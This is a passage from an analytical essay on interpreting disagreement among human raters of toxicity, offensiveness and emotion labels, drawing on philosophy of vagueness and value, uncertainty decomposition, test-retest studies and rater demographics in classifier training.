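The last column also shows what share of raters would agree if each reader had a personal boundary on the same scale. The third statement sounds clearly false, which counts against the minimum rule. Ripley's students often accepted statements like the fourth, which counts against the probabilities. Each side attributes its awkward case to how people use sentences in conversation rather than to what the sentences mean, and Cremers and Kalvelyte consider the debate open.

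Even if truth comes in degrees, the share of raters who agree is a doubtful way to measure them. Suppose every rater finds "Well done, genius" half insulting and votes more or less at random. About 50% will call it insulting. The share will also be 50% if half the raters find the comment plainly insulting and the other half find it plainly harmless. Yes/no votes can't distinguish these cases, but asking raters to mark how insulting the comment is on a slider could.

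The comment about beating pupils is another example. If the share of raters who call it harmful were its degree of harmfulness, it would have become nine times as harmful in seventy years, even if beatings hurt as much then as they do now. A fuzzy logician can sensibly answer that the degree depends on the comment and the meaning of "harmful", and that the share is only a rough guide to it. The same answer works for the slur, which could be only slightly offensive among friends even though 60% of readers object.

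A degree of truth is also not a probability. If a comment is insulting to degree 0.5, there is no event that happens half the time. A researcher could check whether a model's scores match the degrees, but could not test the scores for calibration, because that requires a yes-or-no answer about whether each comment is insulting.

### Realism

Opinion on beating pupils moved from 10% to 90%. The two groups disagree about how adults should treat children, not about where "harmful" begins, so vagueness does not explain the change.

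We can't tell from the votes alone whether such a disagreement has a right answer. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, divide the variation in labels into plausible differences of view and errors. They point out that researchers use circular reasoning to tell the two apart, treating disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

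Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the comment about beating has a standard-met probability, and the share of raters who call it harmful is evidence for that probability, as it is for a code word. But the evidence can be badly misleading. Suppose that seventy years ago only one of ten raters had called the comment harmful, and a statistician assumed that each rater was independently right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, the statistician would have given the comment about a 1 in 900 chance of being harmful. If the comment was harmful all along, the statistician's mistake was to treat the judgments of people with the same upbringing as independent.

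A realist can ask whether a particular use of the slur wrongs anyone. The answer may depend on who says it to whom, and gay readers may be better judges of that. For the sarcastic reply, a realist can let convention settle what "insulting" means and argue only about whether mocking a stranger's cake is wrong.

The practical objection is that no independent test shows whether a moral judgment is correct, so a developer can't measure how often raters are right about harm. Moral realists can reply that a probability may exist even if nobody can measure it well. They can also point out that most people who condemn beating pupils think earlier generations were mistaken, not just that attitudes have changed, which realism easily explains.

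### Relativism and faultless disagreement

Disagreements about taste seem different. If Ann believes that liquorice is tasty and Ben believes it isn't, they appear to disagree, but neither seems to have made a mistake. The philosopher Max Kölbel calls this faultless disagreement. He explains it by making truth relative to a perspective, so that "liquorice is tasty" can be true for Ann and false for Ben.

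If "insulting" is like "tasty" in that it depends on a person's standards, we can't give a probability that a comment meets the standard until somebody says whose standards count. For a reader whose standards are known, that probability is 0 or 1 once all the relevant facts are known too. The share of raters who agree is then the fraction of readers for whom the claim is true, provided that they all apply their own standards correctly. It is still not the probability that the comment is insulting in general, because relativists don't think a comment can be insulting independently of anyone's standards.

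This works well for "Well done, genius." It also works for the slur, where 60% of all readers and 20% of gay readers can each be right by their own standards. But it seems to excuse the readers of seventy years ago, since beating pupils was harmless by their standards.

John MacFarlane answers this with a version of relativism in which the truth of such a claim depends on the standards of the person assessing it, not the person who made it. A reader who assesses the old majority's opinion by today's standards can correctly call it false, and someone who has changed their mind since then should take back what they said. Someone with the old standards could also correctly call our opinion false.

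Critics also ask whether Ann and Ben really disagree. If Ann only means that liquorice is tasty to her, Ben has no reason to contradict her. Relativists reply that this problem is a reason to prefer their theory to one on which people only describe their own tastes. On their theory, Ann and Ben are assessing the same claim, and neither could accept the other's view without giving up their own.

### Expressivism

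Expressivists think that calling something wrong mainly expresses disapproval instead of describing a fact. If calling a comment harmful also mainly expresses disapproval, the 90% share is the share of raters who disapprove of it. On the simplest version of the view, there is no fact about whether the comment meets a standard for harm, so a model can't meaningfully estimate the probability that it does.

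Most of the words in a rating task both describe something and express an attitude towards it. Everyone agrees that the stranger who wrote "Well done, genius" meant to mock the cook, so raters split only over whether to object. The gay readers who accept the greeting and the others who don't may likewise disagree only about how to feel about it. An expressivist can disapprove of past beatings of pupils, including those that nobody minded at the time, and can therefore condemn the old majority as firmly as a realist does.

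The simple version, in which moral judgments are only attitudes of varying strength, has trouble accounting for both how wrong someone thinks an act is and how certain they are. Someone who says "that's probably wrong" is expressing uncertainty, not weak disapproval. A person can be certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong while being unsure whether eating meat is very wrong.

Simon Blackburn and other "quasi-realists" argue that expressivists are entitled to talk of truth, because "it is true that beating pupils is wrong" means no more than "beating pupils is wrong". On their view, being unsure about a value judgment is, roughly, suspecting that your attitude would change if you thought about it longer or better. A moderator could then have a standard-met probability of 0.8 that a comment is harmful. But that probability would reflect the moderator's own uncertainty, and other people's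 votes would affect it only as far as the moderator respects their judgment.

### Toxicity as a reaction

Some properties may consist in how people react. A popular account of colour holds that to be red is to look red to normal viewers in normal light. Perspective's definition of toxicity, which mentions making someone want to leave a conversation, suggests similar treatment. Spelled out, a response-dependent account would be:

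A comment is toxic if and only if at least a fraction *t* of group *G* would have reaction *R* to it in circumstances *C*.

A standard-met probability exists on this account, and the share of raters who agree is more relevant here than on any other account. If the raters are a fair sample of *G* and their labels report reaction *R*, the share estimates the quantity that has to reach *t*, not the probability that it does.

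However, the labels may not record the raters' own reactions. A rater who answers "Would this make someone leave?" is predicting other people's behaviour and can be wrong about it, whereas a rater who answers "Does this make you want to leave?" is reporting their own reaction.

If the threshold *t* is one half, the slur is offensive when the group *G* is all readers, but not when *G* is gay readers. "Well done, genius" is exactly at the threshold, and one fewer vote for "toxic" would make it harmless. A developer could instead drop the threshold and define toxicity as the share, which would make the comment 50% toxic. The model should then match the share because the share is the quantity of interest, like a temperature, and not because it is the probability that the comment is toxic.

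Beating pupils is the hardest case for this account. If being harmful consisted in how most people react, recommending beatings would have been harmless seventy years ago and become harmful when opinion changed. One reply is to define *G* as today's readers, whenever the comment was written, but people seventy years ago could have chosen their own generation in the same way. Another is to ask how people would react if they were calm and fully informed, but then the actual share is only evidence of that ideal reaction, and the account is close to realism.

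The view that people's reactions determine the correct label is easier to defend if it is limited to certain labels. Whether a word is offensive plausibly does depend on how people react to it, and a word that was offensive in the 1950s might offend nobody now. Whether something harms a child doesn't depend on raters' reactions, so a classifier that uses one "toxicity" score for both risks confusing the two.

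### Rules and opinions

A site can avoid some of these questions by writing a rule. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways of collecting labels. In the prescriptive approach, developers give raters a guideline and want them to apply it uniformly. In the descriptive approach, developers ask for the raters' own views and welcome differences.

Suppose the rule is "no slurs, whoever uses them". The gay man's greeting breaks it, and a rater who answers "no" because the greeting is friendly has misapplied the rule, even if they are right that the greeting isn't offensive. Under the rule "Do not recommend violence against children", the verdict on the third comment would also be the same in any decade. A standard-met probability exists in both cases. The share is evidence for it, and developers can correct the share for the raters' error rates.

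If the question is "Do you find this offensive?", a reader who sincerely answers "no" can't be mistaken in the way that someone judging whether a comment breaks a rule can be, whatever other readers think. Realists, relativists and expressivists can all agree that the share of readers who answer "yes" is then the right target for a model that predicts the next answer. They begin to disagree when the site treats the answers as showing that the comment *is* offensive.

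Raters can still make errors on either question. Gruber and colleagues stress that the same labels can contain both legitimate variation and mistakes. A rater asked for an opinion may misread the comment or click the wrong button, and some raters answer differently when asked again.

Rules also rarely remove vagueness completely. "No insults" leaves it unclear whether "Well done, genius" is allowed, while "no insults, including sarcastic praise" settles that case. But making a rule more precise can change what it is about. Black gives the example of replacing "the hall was half full" with "exactly half the seats were occupied." One extra person would make the precise statement false, but not the original. Similarly, a list of banned phrases would be easy to apply, but it would no longer be a rule against insults.

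Many rating tasks fall between the two approaches. Raters get a short definition that uses words like "rude" or "unreasonable," and each has to decide what those words cover. If seven of ten say a comment is toxic, the other three may have misapplied the definition, or they may draw the line elsewhere or hold different values. A developer can learn more by asking them why. Gruber and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Weber-Genzel and others in which annotators explained their labels and then judged in a second round whether the labels and explanations were valid. A developer can correct the vote of a rater who says "I missed the sarcasm," but a rater who says "I saw the sarcasm, and it's only a cake" hasn't reported an error.

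## Whether disagreement among raters is irreducible randomness

Many machine-learning researchers treat disagreement among raters as a kind of chance, like the roll of a die, without considering why raters disagree. They call this aleatoric uncertainty. If they are right, and 70% of raters give a comment a certain label, a model that assigns that label a probability of 0.7 has learned all there is to learn about how people will label the comment.

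### The usual argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Raters give the same text different labels.
2. Training the model on more texts would not make the raters agree.
3. Uncertainty that more data can't remove is aleatoric, so the disagreement is aleatoric.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to a restaurant review: "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A classifier might give a 60% chance that this is praise for the service. It may have seen too few phrases like "I suppose", which would be epistemic uncertainty. Or the review itself may be ambivalent, so that competent raters could disagree "even with unlimited training data", which Mukherjee and colleagues class as aleatoric.

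Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, reason the same way about photographs of faces. They hold that raters disagree because some expressions are ambiguous, and that more data can't reduce this. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, give a dice roll as an example of irreducible uncertainty and treat disagreement between raters as a sign of such uncertainty.

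Step 2 is true. Ten thousand more votes on the same comment would give a more exact measure of the share, but the next vote would be as hard to predict as before. Step 3 doesn't follow, though, because there are other kinds of data besides more texts and more votes.

### Two panels with the same share

Two hypothetical panels of 100 people judge the same comment. On the steady panel, 70 people always say "toxic" and the other 30 always say "not toxic". On the wavering panel, each person answers at random, saying "toxic" 70% of the time. On both panels, the share of people who say "toxic" is about 0.7, and the probability that the next rater says it is 0.7.

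If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of a random rater's vote is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on both panels. Let *p*ᵣ be the probability that rater *r* says yes. The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(vote) = Var(*p*ᵣ) + E[*p*ᵣ(1 − *p*ᵣ)]

Var(*p*ᵣ) measures how much raters differ from one another, and E[*p*ᵣ(1 − *p*ᵣ)] measures how much each rater's own answer varies, on average. On the steady panel every *p*ᵣ is 0 or 1, so no rater's own answer varies. On the wavering panel every *p*ᵣ is 0.7, so the raters don't differ from one another.

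| | Variance between raters | Variance within raters | Chance that a rater repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady panel | 0.21 | 0 | 100% |
| Wavering panel | 0 | 0.21 | 58% |

The 58% is the chance of two yeses or two noes in a row, 0.7² + 0.3².

Someone who knows who the next rater is and how that person usually votes can predict the vote perfectly on the steady panel, but this knowledge doesn't help on the wavering panel. Colour blindness is a real example of steady disagreement. Verheyen, White and Égré point out in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that a colour-blind person may consistently call a light a different colour from most people, without feeling any doubt. Someone could predict this disagreement from an eye test.

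"Irreducible" therefore means "irreducible given certain information". Even the wavering panel's votes might only look random. If people's answers depend on how tired they are or which comment they just read, a researcher who recorded those things could predict some of the votes.

A classifier that receives only the text can't use a rater's identity, so the variance of 0.21 is a floor for it on both panels, however many comments it trains on. This is a good reason to use the share as the target for the next-rater probability. But the floor comes from what the developer chose to give the model. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that shares one representation of the text but predicts each rater's label separately. The probability that a particular reader will object is 0.7 for everyone on the wavering panel, but not for anyone on the steady panel.

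Vasilakes and colleagues instead count a rater's inconsistency as measurement noise, and disagreement between perfectly reliable raters as uncertainty inherent in the text. By that standard, the steady panel's split is the inherent one, even though its uncertainty disappears once you know who is voting.

The classification also affects what developers do. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend collecting more data when epistemic uncertainty is high and sending a text to human review when aleatoric uncertainty is high. But a reviewer who judges the comment as the raters did will call it toxic with probability 0.7, which adds one more vote to a split the developer already knew about. Review helps only if the reviewer has information the raters lacked, such as the site's rule or the rest of the thread.

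### Asking the same raters again

Real raters fall somewhere between the two panels, and researchers can find out where by asking them twice. If each rater has a fixed tendency and their two answers are otherwise independent, the fraction of the variance that lies within raters is

(1 − how often raters repeat themselves) / (1 − how often two different raters agree)

This is 0 for the steady panel and 1 for the wavering one.

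McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, and asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed with each other about in-between items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

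Overall, 17% of the answers went against the majority, and 12% changed after a month. By the formula, between 43% and 71% of the variation is within students. This is a range because the 17% doesn't determine exactly how often two students agree. In a 2006 replication, the corresponding figures were 19% and 10%, so about a third to a half of the variation was within people.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, did the same with labelling tasks for language models. They found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive report how often raters agree with themselves. They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks and relabel them two weeks later. The table's last column shows the formula applied to their results.

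| Task | Same rater repeats the label | Two raters agree | Variation within raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |

On this evidence, the raters were much closer to the wavering panel. About a quarter of the time, a reader who called a borderline text offensive would call it harmless two weeks later. However, Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, and 16 people is a small group. The formula also counts careless clicks and lasting changes of mind as wavering.

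*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about judging whether one sentence follows from another. Raters could pick several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of responses had only one, so the paper attributes much of the variation to differences between people. This is weak evidence for a steady panel, because a rater can be sure of one answer today and of another in two weeks. A single round of labels can't show which panel the raters resemble.

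Some raters do seem more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, while correlations between different raters ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. By contrast, in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the segments were similar but the labels often differed. Self-agreement on the labels was 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the expert had devised them. We can't generalize much from one reader, but expertise evidently doesn't guarantee consistency.

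The formula's assumption of fixed tendencies can also fail. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored 250 of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either rater's second scores correlated with their own first scores. People with fixed tendencies and a constant amount of randomness should agree with themselves at least as well as with others. Both raters had probably changed how they used the scale, and in similar ways.

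Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students twice, a month apart, whether 132 items belonged to certain categories. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories and 19% for improvised ones such as "Things You Rescue from a Burning House". For each category, a statistical model sorted the students into two groups that seemed to use different criteria. For example, someone who thinks of sport as competition will count chess and may leave out hiking, while someone who thinks of it as physical effort will do the reverse. Between the sessions, 73% of the students switched groups for at least one category. This figure is probably high because the researchers had picked categories where people were known to use different criteria. A student who changes their answer about hiking may therefore be applying a different criterion, and knowing which one would make the answer more predictable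 than a coin toss.

Asking raters the same question twice did not show why they disagreed with each other in a study by Abercrombie and colleagues. They suggested that raters who repeat their answers but disagree with others have different perspectives, while raters who change their answers and disagree with others are facing an ambiguous or difficult text. To check this, two researchers marked the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relationship with how consistent the raters had been, and the two researchers often disagreed with each other on how to mark an item.

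### Whether discussion removes disagreement

If raters settle their differences by talking, their disagreement was reducible in at least one sense. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) predicts that whether they can do so depends on why they disagree. Researchers can generally resolve disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, but they should keep disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

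The results for hateful and aggressive posts are mixed:

- For *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of comments in Indian languages, raters discussed their differences and reached agreement in most cases.
- For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of raters in a project on Myanmar labelled the same posts, and average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round.
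- According to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), raters for a hate-speech competition met at least twice per language to discuss borderline cases, and often still could not agree.

The Myanmar figure is less impressive than it looks, because hate speech was rare. If one post in a hundred is hateful, a rater who marks everything as harmless agrees on 99% of posts with a rater who labels every post correctly. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how to reduce uncertainty in group judgments, adds that a discussion's success can depend on whether people know how to argue well and whether the group's members are compatible. Some raters may also give in without being persuaded, and none of these agreement figures shows how often that happens.

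Discussion reduces disagreement by replacing the raters' votes with new ones, whereas knowing who the raters are makes the original votes easier to predict. Suppose seven of ten raters call a sarcastic comment insulting, and the other three change their minds once somebody explains the sarcasm. The share who call it insulting rises from 0.7 to 1, but a new reader who hasn't heard the explanation will still call it insulting with probability of about 0.7. A developer who wants to predict that reader's reaction should keep the original votes. If the developer instead wants to know whether the comment breaks a rule that covers sarcastic insults, the votes after the discussion are better evidence, provided the three raters had only missed the sarcasm.

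### The model's own ignorance

So far the share has been known, but a classifier has to estimate it for a new comment. Lourie and colleagues note that a score of 0.5 may then mean that the raters would all agree but the classifier can't tell which way, rather than that they would split evenly.

The same goes for 0.7. Suppose a model can't tell 100 comments apart, and every reader would call 70 of them toxic and the other 30 harmless. The correct next-rater probability for each is 0.7, just as it is for a comment judged by either panel. Repeat answers and agreement between raters distinguish the three cases:

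| | Same rater answers the same way twice | Two raters agree on a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady panel | 100% | 58% |
| Wavering panel | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone agrees, but the model doesn't know on what | 100% | 100% |

In the last case the uncertainty is entirely the model's.

Lourie and colleagues' curve over the possible shares is meant to show this last kind of uncertainty. They call the method a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, and for a yes/no question it works like this:

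1. The network produces one raw number for each answer. Raising *e* to the power of each gives two positive numbers, *a* for yes and *b* for no.
2. These define a curve over θ, the share of the population who would say yes. Its height is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.
3. Averaging over the curve gives the probability of the votes that the raters actually cast. For *k* yeses and *n* − *k* noes in a given order, it is [*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1) × *b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + *n* − *k* − 1)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)].
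4. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller.

Suppose four raters label a comment that scores 0.5. With *a* and *b* both at 100, the model expects an even split, and with both at 0.1, it expects near-unanimity. The probability of four yeses in the second case is (0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1 × 3.1) / (0.2 × 1.2 × 2.2 × 3.2), or 0.42. The penalties are:

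| Votes | Single score of 0.5 | Curve with *a* = *b* = 100 | Curve with *a* = *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four yeses | 2.77 | 2.74 | 0.86 |
| Two yeses and two noes | 2.77 | 2.78 | 4.94 |

Ordinary cross-entropy gives both sets of votes the same penalty, so a model trained with it can't learn the difference. With the curve, the model learns small values of *a* and *b* if comments like this one usually get unanimous votes, and large values if they usually get split votes. This requires at least two votes on some comments, because with one vote each, the probability of a yes is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.5 for both curves.

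In Lourie and colleagues' experiments on stories from Reddit, the curve predicted votes about as well as ordinary soft labels did. RoBERTa had a cross-entropy of 1.027 with either method. The curve's advantage is the extra information in its width, but these experiments didn't test whether the width was right.

They also estimated that the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach on the test stories, by predicting the exact share of the community behind each verdict, is about 0.74, compared with 1.03 for their best model. Roughly 70% of that model's cross-entropy therefore came from disagreement that no text-only model could predict, and the rest came from its mistakes. On a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions, disagreement accounted for nearly 90% of the cross-entropy.

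The curve's width reflects how much the shares varied among training comments that the model treats as similar. If a comment is unlike anything in the training data, the model has not learned what *a* and *b* should be, and it may output a narrow curve in the wrong place. The curve also describes only the share, so a model that could accurately predict the share for either panel would output the same narrow peak at 0.7.

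Vasilakes and colleagues build the uncertainty into the training target instead. They ask how sure each rater is and give less weight to less confident votes. If seven raters say yes and three say no, and all ten are half sure, their formula gives *a* = 15 and *b* = 7, with a mean of 0.68. But if every rater is completely sure and reliable, the target is exactly 0.7 with no spread, the same as it would be for a thousand such raters who split the same way. Ten confident votes don't determine a whole population's opinion that precisely.

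### Current methods for separating the two

A more common method is to train several copies of a model with different random starting points and see whether they agree. Researchers measure uncertainty with entropy, which for a yes/no question is −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]. It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. They then calculate:

- total uncertainty, the entropy of the copies' average prediction
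- "aleatoric" uncertainty, the average of the copies' separate entropies
- "epistemic" uncertainty, the difference between the two

If two copies both output 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but only 0.06 is aleatoric and 0.64 is epistemic (figures are rounded).

Inoshita and Ueno tested this on photographs of faces, each of which ten raters had labeled with one of eight emotions. They trained five copies of an image model on the majority labels. Across 3,563 test images, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.66 with the raters' disagreement, but the epistemic score also had a correlation of 0.59. A likely reason is that the majority label is almost arbitrary when raters split evenly, so the copies learn different answers for such faces. The epistemic score then partly measures disagreement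 among people, which it was supposed to exclude. A single model trained on the share of raters who chose each emotion tracked disagreement slightly better than either score, with a correlation of 0.67.

The epistemic score was only marginally better than the aleatoric score at detecting damaged images, such as blurred ones, though it should have a clear advantage because the model hasn't learned to classify them. Given one damaged and one clean image, the epistemic score ranked the damaged one as more uncertain about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the aleatoric score and 50% for guessing.

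Inoshita and Ueno still argue that the separation is useful in practice, because a system could reject damaged images while keeping clear photographs of ambiguous faces. When they set the epistemic score to reject 70% of the damaged images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, nearly twice as many as an ordinary confidence score did. But rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces, so both scores rejected a larger share of ambiguous faces than of damaged images.

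The same two researchers found a similar result with text in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026), which used Reddit comments that raters had labelled with 28 emotions. Emotions with more disagreement tended to have higher aleatoric scores. The correlation was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. The comparison was between whole emotions, so it can't show whether the score identifies the individual comments that raters disagree about.

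Mukherjee and colleagues avoid mixing the two scores by taking them from different parts of the model. The epistemic score is the spread among five small predictors, and the aleatoric score comes from a separate output that learns to predict disagreement directly from the raters' labels. With one of the smaller language models they tried, this output correlated at 0.74 with how often raters answered "unknown" about restaurant reviews. Its correlation with disagreement was 0.41 for hate speech and only 0.18 for emotions. This is a sensible way to predict disagreement, but calling the result aleatoric adds nothing, because the output would be the same for the steady panel, where the disagreement disappears once the raters are known, and the wavering panel, where it remains.

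A model's uncertainty is also a poor substitute for human ratings. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, used 29 models to compare human disagreement with several measures of how difficult models found each item. The measures were only loosely related, and the items people disagreed on more weren't always harder for the models.

None of these methods uses repeat answers from the same raters, so they can't show whether individual raters answer consistently. A developer could test this by sending a few hundred comments to the same raters twice, some weeks apart, and recording who gave each answer. If most raters give the same answers both times, predicting individual readers' answers is worth trying. If raters match their own earlier answers no more often than they match other raters' answers, knowing who the reader is won't help,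 and the share of raters who agree is the best available forecast for each reader.

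## Whose share it is and how the question was asked

A rater share is a forecast about people like those who voted, so it depends on who the voters are. Suppose a comment repeats a stereotype about a minority. Of the minority's members, 80% would call it toxic, but only 10% of everyone else would. If a fraction *g* of the rater pool belongs to the minority, the expected share is

0.8*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) = 0.1 + 0.7*g*

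The share of raters who call the comment toxic is 0.17 in a pool with 10% minority members and 0.45 in an evenly divided pool. The majority label becomes "toxic" once minority members make up more than 57% of the pool. Only the makeup of the pool changes, while the comment and each person's opinion of it stay the same.

### The reference class problem

A frequency describes a class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes. If the comment's next reader is a religious woman of 30 from the minority, a statistician could forecast her vote from the frequency among all the site's readers, among women, among religious people or among the minority. These frequencies will usually differ, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem.

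The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other interpretations of probability have this problem too. Someone who treats probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts about the reader to consider. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, 0.17 is the probability of a "toxic" vote given a random member of the first pool, 0.8 is the probability given a member of the minority, and there is no unconditional probability that would make one of them right and the other wrong.

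Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible for predicting one reader's vote, because the votes are no longer exchangeable once the developer knows which raters belong to the minority. But as classes narrow, they soon contain too few raters. A panel of 100 from the first pool has about ten minority members, so the share of the minority who agree has a standard error of about 0.13. If only one of the ten is also a religious woman of about 30, the frequency in her class can only be 0 or 1.

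The right class also depends on what a site wants to know, and it isn't always the narrowest. A site should use its whole readership to forecast how a typical reader would vote, and the minority to learn whether the comment will drive minority members away.

### Evidence that background matters

The survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each. They rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment, and the raters disagreed at least somewhat on 85% of them. The researchers then estimated how each rater trait changes the odds that a person calls a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table converts their figures into probabilities for a comment that 30% of the comparison group would call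 toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds multiplied by | Probability instead of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Past target of toxic content | Never a target | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

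The model multiplies the odds for people with several traits, so it predicts that an LGBTQ+ person for whom religion is very important would call the same comment toxic 56% of the time. Men, women and non-binary people did not differ significantly, nor did liberals and conservatives.

These are averages over all kinds of comments, and the gaps could be much larger on comments about a particular group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues looked for such gaps in *ModelCitizens* (2025), a set of 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group discussed (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each post. The ingroup and outgroup reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

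Some of that disagreement is probably chance. If everyone came from one population that split 70 to 30 on a post, two panels of three would reach different majorities 34% of the time. The direction of the differences is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. The outgroup called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, it more often missed harm that the ingroup saw. So a developer can't assume that adding members of a targeted group will raise the share of raters who call a post toxic.

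The raters in *ModelCitizens* had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Outgroup raters were guessing how other people would react, and some of them presumably guessed wrong. Suvarna and colleagues treat the ingroup's ratings as correct, which is reasonable for that question, although three members can't represent a whole group.

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harm is not Universal* that a single definition of harm overlooks some communities. They used 2,400 computer-generated pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Standard safety detectors had passed every picture, but 32% of those showing people who are blind or have low vision and 38% of those showing people with dwarfism broke guidelines written for those communities. Some showed blind people in blindfolds, for example, or adults with dwarfism as fantasy characters.

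Five experts who work with the two communities applied the guidelines, so that community members would not have to look at offensive images. Usually one expert judged each picture. The percentages therefore measure how often pictures failed a written standard that two advocacy organisations had helped to refine, not what share of raters, or of blind people, would object to a given picture.

### Models of particular raters and groups

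A model can predict each rater's answer instead of one share for everybody, as the model in *Dealing with Disagreements*, by Davani and colleagues, does. The average of those predictions is the predicted share for the pool, and a developer can change the weights to predict the share for a different pool without collecting new votes. For example, if the predicted share for the stereotype is 80% in the minority and 10% among everyone else, and 30% of a site's readers belong to the minority, the predicted share for the site is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

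Jury learning, a related method developed by Gordon and colleagues, lets moderators choose whose views a toxicity classifier should reflect, as Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) explains. A jury of twelve with two minority members would have an expected share of 0.22, while one with six minority members would have 0.45. The method doesn't solve the reference class problem, but it makes the moderator choose a class openly, whereas an ordinary soft label uses whoever signed up to rate comments.

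Such models can also fill gaps in small panels. When 10% of the pool belongs to the minority, 66% of four-person panels have no minority member. A model can learn from minority members' votes on other comments and predict how they would have voted on a comment none of them saw. But if the pool contains only a few minority members, the model will reproduce the opinions of those few.

Knowing a person's demographic group seems to help predict their toxicity ratings much less than knowing how they rated other comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* tested this by keeping the classifier's scores but changing the cut-off above which a comment counts as toxic. Choosing a cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. The size of the second gain is uncertain because each person had rated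 only 20 comments, and a cut-off fitted to so few can reflect chance patterns. Both figures come from classifiers available in 2021, and a current language model might make better use of either kind of information.

A calculation with the survey's odds suggests why demographics add so little. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the participants. If 41% of them and 30% of the others would call a comment toxic, the overall share is 0.318, and group membership accounts for this fraction of the variance in votes:

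(0.16 × 0.84 × 0.113²) / (0.318 × 0.682) ≈ 0.008

Knowing which raters are LGBTQ+ would remove less than 1% of the squared error in predicting individual votes, even though the difference between the groups is statistically significant. For the stereotype, where the two groups' rates are 0.8 and 0.1 and the pool is evenly divided, knowing group membership would remove about half the squared error. Demographic information may therefore add almost nothing for most comments but help a great deal with a few.

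### What the raters were asked

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines the probability behind a rater share relative to the population of raters, the guideline they follow, the context they see and the labels they can choose from. Changing the guideline, context or labels can change the share even if the same people vote.

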